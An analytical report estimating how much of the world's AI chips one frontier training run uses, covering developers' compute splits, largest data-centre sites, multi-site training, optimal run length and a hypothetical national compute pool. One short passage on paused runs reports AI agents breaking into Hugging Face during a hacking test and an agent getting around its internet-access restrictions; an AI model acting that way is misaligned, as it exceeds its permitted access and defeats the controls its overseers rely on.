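In the base case, the largest run's growth would slow from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year once it reached the ceiling. Its size relative to the old trend would then halve each year. After two years, the run would be a quarter of the size the trend implied, though still more than six times as large as when it reached the ceiling.

The stock would keep growing for years even if chip sales stopped growing. On current trends, manufacturers will sell about 10 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026, bringing the total sold to 49 million. If sales then stayed at 10 million a quarter, the total would still grow 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.4-fold in 2028 and 1.3-fold in 2029. If chips last five years, the stock would level off at about 200 million H100e, when old chips would retire as fast as new ones arrived. If spending stayed constant instead, the stock would grow for longer,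 because the same money would buy more computing power over time.

The earlier forecasts also described a slowdown. Carey expected growth to return to the pace of Moore's law, the long-standing tendency of chips to double in computing power about every two years. *Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning* similarly assumed that growth would return to a doubling about every 20 months, or 1.5-fold a year.

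Models can also improve without larger runs. Lohn and Musser noted that by 2018 developers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, with one twenty-fifth of the original computation. That works out to an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. They doubted that such gains could fully replace the 300,000-fold growth in compute over the same period.

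## The view that a single run is no longer where most compute goes

The largest run's share of the world's AI chips may stay flat or fall even while the leading developers take a growing part of the stock, because those developers now use most of their chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve users. If so, the share could be low without compute being widely spread, or flat without runs having reached a ceiling.

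### How developers divide their compute

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI gave to investors that September, which put the year's compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which raises the research spending to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

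Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI thinks its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $390 million, out of about $480 million for all the final runs. The next table shows the full breakdown, with calculated and rounded shares.

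| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The other R&D included experiments at various scales, basic research, models that OpenAI never released, and the production of synthetic data (training material that AI models generate). The investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, so the totals are approximate. But the final runs would have had to cost five times Epoch AI's estimate to make up half of R&D.

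A run that takes a small part of a year's spending can still use much of a developer's fleet while it lasts. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily during 2024, it had about 200,000 H100e by mid-year, and GPT-4.5 used 20 to 50% of them. The run also used 1.4 to 3.6% of the world's chips, about the same share as Grok-3 and Grok 4. These figures are all calculated. At 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the middle estimates imply about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three times the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models. This supports the view that GPT-4.5 was closer to Grok-3 in scale than that list suggests.

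Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, allowing one quarter between the spending and the release. The last column is calculated.

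| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share of it | R&D spending ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Training it cost between $5 million and $51 million, and the central estimate of $18 million is about 40% of the cost of all MiniMax's final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total would still include the experiments behind them.

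Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments. Such companies can learn from published research, train on the outputs of better models, or know that something is possible because another company has done it. They should be able to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. If the prediction is right, the companies that carry out the largest final runs spend the smallest share of their R&D compute on them.

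These are shares of spending. The shares of FLOP would be different because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while jobs fail or researchers look for errors. If experiments reached half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs would account for a calculated 17.5% of the FLOP in OpenAI's R&D, compared with 9.6% of the spending. Spending is the better guide to the occupancy share, because a chip waiting for the next experiment is still unavailable for anything else.

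Earlier estimates gave the final run a larger part. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, the final run is 45% of the total. They drew on four cases:

- The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much compute as the largest one, without counting failed runs or other experiments.
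- The developers of BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, used about 63% of their compute on smaller models, which makes the total 2.7 times the final run (arithmetic).
- Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B, their attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- Across Meta's AI infrastructure, one estimate gave one unit of compute for experiments to every two for training, or a ratio of 1.5.

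The apparent change from about 2 to about 10 comes partly from a change of definition. Cottier and colleagues counted the work that led to one model, while the OpenAI figure covers all the company's research in a year, including work on video and on later models. No published estimate applies the same definition to both periods, so the size of the decline is unknown.

### How the share can stay flat

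OpenAI has also shifted more of its compute to inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas R&D accounted for 74% of the spending in 2024. This shift could offset the growth in OpenAI's share of the world's chips, as the next table shows.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips at year-end | 7.3% | 10.9% |
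| R&D as a share of OpenAI's compute | 74% | 50% |
| Final runs as a share of R&D | 9.6% | 9.6% (assumed) |
| Final runs as a share of the world's compute | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The last row is the product of the other three. OpenAI's share of the world's chips rose by half, but the share that went to its final runs did not change. The result is only illustrative because it combines year-end chip counts with annual spending, and because nobody has estimated the third row for 2025.

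Anthropic's compute moved in the opposite direction, away from serving customers and toward R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reported that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that at most 27% of it went to serving customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%, up from about 52%. These lower limits are partly the outlet's own estimates. One reason for the change is that Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high.

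Compute is therefore not always shifting towards inference. Anthropic's figures are still consistent with its largest run taking a small share of compute, because they combine final runs with experiments and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how much any single run uses.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a flagship model that used less training compute than its predecessor even though its developer's compute had grown. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the change to post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning.

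Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September of that year, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, at a small fraction of the cost. A developer could therefore reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training spending stays at $2 million, which cuts the total to about a ninth. The actual saving depends on the task, and Epoch AI had limited data for estimating it.

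This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself or continue post-training a smaller model until it had used as much. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and preparation to do either. Reinforcement learning at a new scale requires many experiments and a large supply of suitable tasks, and each experiment needs more compute with a larger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, since Anthropic's models had been better at programming. Epoch AI doubts that the lower cost of serving a smaller model was decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

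OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. Measuring OpenAI's growth by its flagship run would have shown a decline in a year when its fleet more than quadrupled. GPT-4.5's run on the same chips would have taken only about 4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and 0.4% of the world's stock (arithmetic).

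Other companies besides OpenAI also held back. Epoch AI found that most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have produced a 56-fold increase over that time (5^2.5 ≈ 56). The models that kept to the trend, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform the others.

However, developers can't save compute for long by scaling up post-training instead of pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months. Any further increase would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run, which is why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

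### Where a run begins and ends

As reinforcement learning grows, it is getting harder to define a single run, because a developer can pretrain one base model and train several products from it. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI's reasoning models of 2024, including o1 and an early version of o3, started from GPT-4o or its smaller version. It assumes that their additional training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Including the base model in each product's total counts the same pretraining several times, but leaving it out can make a major new model appear to have needed almost no compute. Denain and Wu avoid the double counting by including each base model only once, which works for a company's annual total but doesn't show how large any one run was.

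Synthetic data creates a similar problem. A developer may train a large model, use it to write training material, and then train a smaller model on that material. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include that of the larger one. A narrow definition includes only the smaller model's one modest run, while a broad definition adds the larger model's run and a large amount of inference.

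A run with a large reinforcement learning stage may also occupy many more chips than its FLOP total suggests. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce many attempts at each task, and producing text uses a chip's arithmetic units less fully than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pretraining on the Chinese companies' chips and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning. At the geometric midpoints of those ranges, the same number of FLOP takes 2.3 times as many chip-hours in reinforcement learning. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10%, which would make the ratio about seven (both ratios are this report's calculations).

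### The largest model share

Kumar and Manning compare the largest run with the total training compute of all the notable models released in the same year. The largest run's share of that total has varied widely.

| Year of release | Largest model | Largest model share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNet-101 | 78% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 46% |
| 2022 | Minerva 540B | 15% |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 37% (calculated) |
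| 2024 | GPT-4o | 10% |

For 2023, Kumar and Manning give 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP for all models, a share of 37%. They treat 2018 as an outlier. In the other years, the share varies between 10% and 46% with no steady trend. Models are counted in the year they were released, so the 2022 value leaves out GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 but released in 2023. That value therefore describes a smaller run than the one that occupied the most chips in 2022.

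The 2024 value is the least reliable. Kumar and Manning chose it to match GPT-4o, the largest model then listed in the database for that year, and they consider the 2024 data probably incomplete. The 10% share also seems not to have lasted into 2025. It implies that all 2024 models together used about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that total grew 4.1-fold in 2025, the median rate in their forecast, Grok 4 alone would have accounted for about 32% of the 2025 total (own calculation).

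Kumar and Manning use the share to forecast how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in AI regulations. They first project total compute for training released models, then choose the largest model's share of it, which sets the size of the biggest run. They distribute the total among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the compute. A smaller share leaves room for more models close in size to the largest. In their example, a share of 50% allows about five models in each tenfold range of size, and a share of 5% allows about 56.

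They expect more developers to train at the largest scale and point to newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. For 2025 to 2028 they therefore give low shares more weight, within limits of 5% and 50%. The median share in their forecast is about 16%, compared with 27.5% if every value in the range were equally likely (arithmetic). This weighting raises their median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 from 68 to 81. Estimates of developers' chips don't support their expectation so far, since the five largest developers increased their combined share of the world's stock from 28% to 38% in 2025.

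The database overstates the largest model's share of compute because it omits many small models, which makes the total too low. It includes only notable models, which must meet one of several criteria, such as 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million. The error is probably modest, because small models use so little compute. If models below a tenth of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's size used twice the compute the database records, the 2023 share would fall only from 37% to 34%. Kumar and Manning also test a much flatter distribution, in which models within a factor of ten of the largest take 68% of the compute. That would lower the 2023 share to 28%. The 34% and 28% figures are arithmetic based on these assumptions.

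A missing large model would matter more. If it was larger than any on record, the true share could be higher than the published one. OpenAI's spending suggests that experiments and inference, which the measure leaves out, take most of a developer's compute, so the largest model can have a high share by this measure and still use a very small share of the world's chips.

### Whether the large runs came back

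The main objection to this view is that the small runs of 2025 were a pause and developers returned to large pretraining runs in late 2025 and 2026. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* sets out the reasoning. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs of all kinds at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, in round numbers 100 times the scale of GPT-4, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also had to serve users and run experiments.

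That obstacle had largely gone by the end of 2025. OpenAI then had about 1.74 million H100e, so 200,000 would have been about 11% of its fleet. Post-training was also becoming more expensive, which made pretraining more attractive by comparison. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was only on hold until reasoning methods stopped giving such cheap gains.

These are good reasons to expect larger runs, but the only evidence that they took place is outsiders' inferences. The unconfirmed estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run in late 2025 starts from a guess about electric power. You, who works with much the same public evidence, did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its training compute could have tested Epoch AI's prediction about GPT-6, but Epoch AI's analyses that autumn gave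 no figure for it.

Even if the estimate is right, the run need not have used a large share of its developer's chips. It implies about 190,000 H100 equivalents, or 16% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 if Anthropic carried out the run. Grok-3 used about half of xAI's chips, and GPT-4.5 used 20 to 50% of OpenAI's. But if the run used 16-bit arithmetic, it would have needed twice as many chips, or 32% of the fleet, which is no lower than GPT-4.5's likely share (all calculated). The return of large runs would show that developers still want them, but not whether the largest run's share of a developer's compute is falling.

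### Runs held back by choice

In 2026 developers also delayed training for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. According to its *Path to Astra*, published in September, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in another training run got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks that summer.

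Longer pauses would probably require an agreement between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own.

A short delay hardly changes the largest run's share. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, starting a run a month late on the same number of chips reduces its share by 7%, for example from 2.5% to 2.3%. A year's delay would reduce that share to 1%, although the developer would probably use more chips by then.

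## How much of the world's compute one run could use at once

In late 2026, one run at a single site could have used about 4% of the world's AI chips. The largest runs since 2022 have probably used 1% to 3%. Reaching the 20% ceiling assumed earlier would have required combining at least eight of the world's largest sites, and no developer has publicly demonstrated training at anything near that scale.

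### The largest single site

Epoch AI tracks the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre. It usually infers a site's capacity from its electrical power, which it estimates from permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. Since August 2024 the record has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The next table compares some of the records with the central estimate of the installed stock on the same date. Each share is the record divided by the stock, which is interpolated from the earlier estimates.

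| Date | Largest site | H100e | World stock (million H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3.5 | 2.9% |
| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.0 | 3.3% |
| 23 June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 8.8 | 3.4% |
| 14 October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 12.7 | 2.9% |
| 23 December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 15.6 | 3.0% |
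| 28 May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 23 | 3.3% |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 | 24 | 4.6% |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 35.5 | 4.2% |

The share stayed near 3% until June 2026, when Colossus 2 raised it to 4.6%, or 3% to 6% with the high and low estimates of the stock. Epoch AI had projected that the site would reach 1.1 million H100e by 1 July, and in the August update of *Colossus 2* it estimates that the site did so on 15 June. That estimate relies on indirect evidence. SpaceX's share prospectus described an expansion of at least 220,000 chips, and Epoch AI judged that the site had enough cooling and power for them.

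The higher share may not last. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e in February 2027 but expects no much larger site before the second half of that year. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, 1.8 million would be only 2.4% of the stock by October 2027 (arithmetic). Three larger sites should then open in quick succession, according to plans from June 2026:

| Planned site | Date | H100e | Share of projected stock (calculated) |
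|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 2.6% |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 4.0% |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 3.8% |

There is no clear sign that the largest site will take a growing share of the world's stock of AI compute. When Epoch AI varied its data to allow for errors, the record for the largest site grew between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, a range that includes the stock's growth rate. The largest machine's share was similar before the AI boom. Pilz and colleagues list Frontier, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as the largest machine of June 2022, with the 16-bit performance of about 14,600 H100s, or about 2.4% of the stock measured in the same format (arithmetic).

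### Power at one site

Pilz and colleagues concluded in 2025 that power would limit the largest machines before chips or money did. Colossus 1 needed about 300 megawatts that March, and the power needed by the leading machines was doubling every year. On that trend, the largest machine would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought a company would struggle to get that much power in one place and might spread its training over several sites instead.

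The largest site has so far grown faster than the trend described by Pilz and colleagues. They extrapolated a machine of 1 million H100e for June 2027, and Colossus 2 reached that size a year earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, Colossus 2 had 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment in late November 2026, which would be about 1.7 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI also found that the record for power at one site was doubling every ten months. If the largest site grew at that rate from 1.7 gigawatts, it would need 9 gigawatts around the end of 2028, so the limit that Pilz and colleagues expected could arrive sooner than they thought.

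For now, the largest known runs are much smaller than the largest sites. The unconfirmed run of late 2025 would have used about 40% of New Carlisle, the largest site at the time. Grok 4's 200,000 chips would have been 14% of Colossus 2 in November 2026. Both percentages are calculated from other figures.

### One site is not always one cluster

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and have the same operator or chip owner. The buildings might not share a network. Even if they do, the developer may divide the chips between several jobs, or several companies may share the site.

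SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming company Cursor share Colossus 2 in this way. Saleem reports in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its Mish-Mash Of GPUs* that another developer, Reflection, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July for part of the site. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, that would rent about 46,000 H100e, or 4% of the site's June capacity (arithmetic).

Stargate Abilene in Texas is a better guide to what one developer could use. It is the largest site for which Epoch AI lists a single user, OpenAI, and it had about 1.02 million H100e in late November 2026, or 2.9% of the stock. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit precision. At that precision and 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 14 times the estimate for Grok 4 (arithmetic). One developer could therefore use a single site for a far larger run than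 any on record, with little or no increase over Grok 4's share.

Mixing different chips reduces how much of a site's compute a run can use. In most large runs, all the chips must finish a step before any can start the next one, so faster chips have to wait for slower ones. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer GB200s, and each GB200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. If every chip received the same amount of work, each GB200 would contribute only as much as an H100. The run would get the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s, out of the site's total of about 275,000. A developer can give the faster chips more work, but that complicates the software. Saleem presents this mixture as the reason SpaceX rented the site out.

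### Training across several sites

A developer would have to connect multiple sites to go well beyond 4%. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different text. In each step, every site calculates a proposed adjustment to each parameter. The sites then average their adjustments and apply the result, so that all copies are identical when the next step starts.

The amount of data depends on the model's size. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes per number, each list contains 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Suppose each step takes ten seconds of computation. A link that carries 1.6 trillion bits a second would need another ten seconds to send the list, so the chips would be idle half the time. With ten times the bandwidth, the transfer would take one second and leave the chips idle about 9% of the time. Developers can avoid part of this delay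 by sending the first results while the chips are still computing the rest.

Delay matters less for this kind of exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometres, which is negligible if the exchange happens once every ten seconds. But a very large model does not fit on one chip, so developers split it over many chips, which have to pass intermediate results to each other throughout the step. A thousand such exchanges in sequence over 1,000 kilometres would add five seconds to every step. Developers therefore have good reason to keep each copy of the model within one site and send only the adjustments between sites.

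The sites can also average their copies of the model less often. With one exchange every 100 steps, the exchanges would take only about 1% of the time, even over the slower link in this example. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of computation. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because a distant site can use a recent copy of the model to produce attempts at tasks and send back only the results.

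Few multi-site training runs are publicly documented. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several AI supercomputers. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) call Colossus 1 the largest single cluster in operation but call Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". In June 2026, Epoch AI still described clusters spanning several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4.5 used at most about 100,000 H100s, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 alone had by June 2026.

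Google has the most obvious use for the technique because its compute is spread across many smaller sites. Its Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln and Council Bluffs sites are within about 100 kilometres of one another. Together they had about 510,000 H100e in June 2026, or 2.1% of the stock, and none had more than 160,000 (arithmetic from Epoch AI's site estimates). There is no public evidence that Google has used all four for one run.

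The next table shows how much linking sites could raise the share in late November 2026 if developers solved the technical problems and stopped all other work at those sites. All shares are calculated.

| Chips used together | H100e (million) | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene alone | 1.02 | 2.9% |
| Colossus 2 alone | 1.48 | 4.2% |
| Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.24 | 6.3% |
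| The world's five largest sites | 4.85 | 14% |

OpenAI uses all three sites in the third row, but it shares the two Fairwater sites with Microsoft. The five sites in the last row have five different owners. A run on 20% of the stock would need about 7.1 million H100e, 2.2 million more than those five sites have together. Three more sites as large as the fifth would only just make up the difference.

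### Chips that a run can't easily use

Most of the world's AI compute is at smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Spread over the database's roughly 99 sites, that works out to an average of about 165,000 H100e each, or 0.5% of the world's stock. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and notes that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 100 megawatts supports about 118,000 H100e, or 0.3% of the stock. Combining dozens of such sites would bring all the problems of multi-site training for little gain.

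Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* reported that 13 large US sites held about 15% of the chips delivered by late 2025. The database's coverage has since grown quickly, but much of the increase came from adding sites to the database, so it isn't evidence of concentration.

Age rules out few chips. About 7 million H100e date from before 2025, or 20% of the stock in November 2026 (arithmetic). Many of these are H100s, which xAI used to train Grok-3, so they can still be used for large runs if a developer has enough of them in one place. There are too few A100s and older chips to matter much.

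Software is a greater obstacle for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that training on Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. Developers could still train on Chinese chips, but it would take longer or cost more. These chips also make up only a few percent of the world's stock.

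The chips that serve customers are often suitable for training. Many are the same Nvidia models that developers train on, and they may be at the same site. But using them would leave customers without service for the weeks or months of the run. Data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, partly because some equipment is idle. However, a long run can't depend on chips that are free only at night, except perhaps to produce reinforcement learning attempts.

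### How long a run can last

A developer could also train for longer on the same chips, but the benefit is limited because chips and training methods keep improving. A developer that starts a two-year run is tied to many of the chips and methods available at the start. A competitor that starts a year later may finish a better model on the same date.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and that the performance a dollar buys in chips grows 1.35-fold. Together, these make a given budget about 4.05 times as effective each year. For a fixed release date, a run of *L* years has to start *L* years earlier, when chips and methods were worse. If the developer can't upgrade them during the run, its result is proportional to:

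L × e^(−rL), where r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.40 per year

This is largest when L = 1/r, or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months. The next table shows the formula's results for other lengths.

| Length of run | Result compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 71% |
| 200 days | 97% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Extending a run from 100 to 200 days improves the result by more than a third, but extending it from 200 days to the optimum of 8.6 months adds only about 3%. Since a longer run also delays the developer's next model, many developers may reasonably stop before the optimum.

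Epoch AI estimates that if frontier training runs keep getting longer at the recent rate, they will reach the optimal length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The optimal length could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because algorithmic progress is hard to measure. The formula would give 12 months if algorithms improved only twofold a year, and 5.7 months if they improved sixfold (arithmetic).

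The limit is also less strict than the formula suggests, because Epoch AI notes that developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort. But they can't avoid the limit entirely, since money spent on chips today can't buy better ones next year. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if the trend continued, the largest runs of 2030 would last about 16 months, longer than the top of Epoch AI's interval.

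### If a country pooled its chips

A government could go further than any company by making several companies combine their chips. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a US project that takes over private computing resources and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Those shares were 0.4% and 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Berg and Ho do not predict that such a project will happen.

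They estimate the run's size in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough computing power for a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Extrapolating Nvidia's sales to US companies gives the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, that many H100s would perform 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days (our calculation), close to their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹, which is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

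If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, about 98 million H100e will be running at the end of 2027, and Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million would be 28% of them. If sales stop growing at the end of 2026, the share would be 34%. Berg and Ho don't give a share of the world's chips, so both percentages are calculated here from their estimate.

The United States could have far more than 27 million H100e by then. Epoch AI found that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the same share of the projected stock would be about 70 million H100e. But companies could own that many chips without being able to use them all in one run, and supplying enough power is a serious difficulty even for 27 million.

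Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, which they think it could obtain at a single site. Their power estimate looks much too low. Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kilowatts of power capacity for each H100e, so 27 million H100e would need about 23 gigawatts at the same efficiency. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had a combined 15.7 gigawatts in late 2026. Part of the difference comes from Berg and Ho's assumptions that chips become 40% more efficient each year and run at 40% utilisation. But utilisation measures how much useful arithmetic a chip does, and a chip can draw much of its full power while it waits for data.

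Berg and Ho also give a more modest estimate, in which pooling makes the largest run four to five times as large if the project uses the same fraction of its chips for that run as companies do now. Multiplying Grok 4's share by four to five gives 10% to 13% of the world's stock, and starting from the unconfirmed run of late 2025 gives 5% to 6% (arithmetic). These shares are more plausible than 28% because they leave chips for experiments and for serving users, although the higher ones would still require a run across several of the world's largest sites. Berg and Ho add that developers need time for test runs before such a large increase, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

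A Chinese project would be much smaller. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power abroad. That works out to about 6% of all the AI compute sold by then, or two-thirds of what OpenAI alone was using. The chips were of several kinds and spread across many places. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026, which works out to about 0.3% of the world's AI compute.
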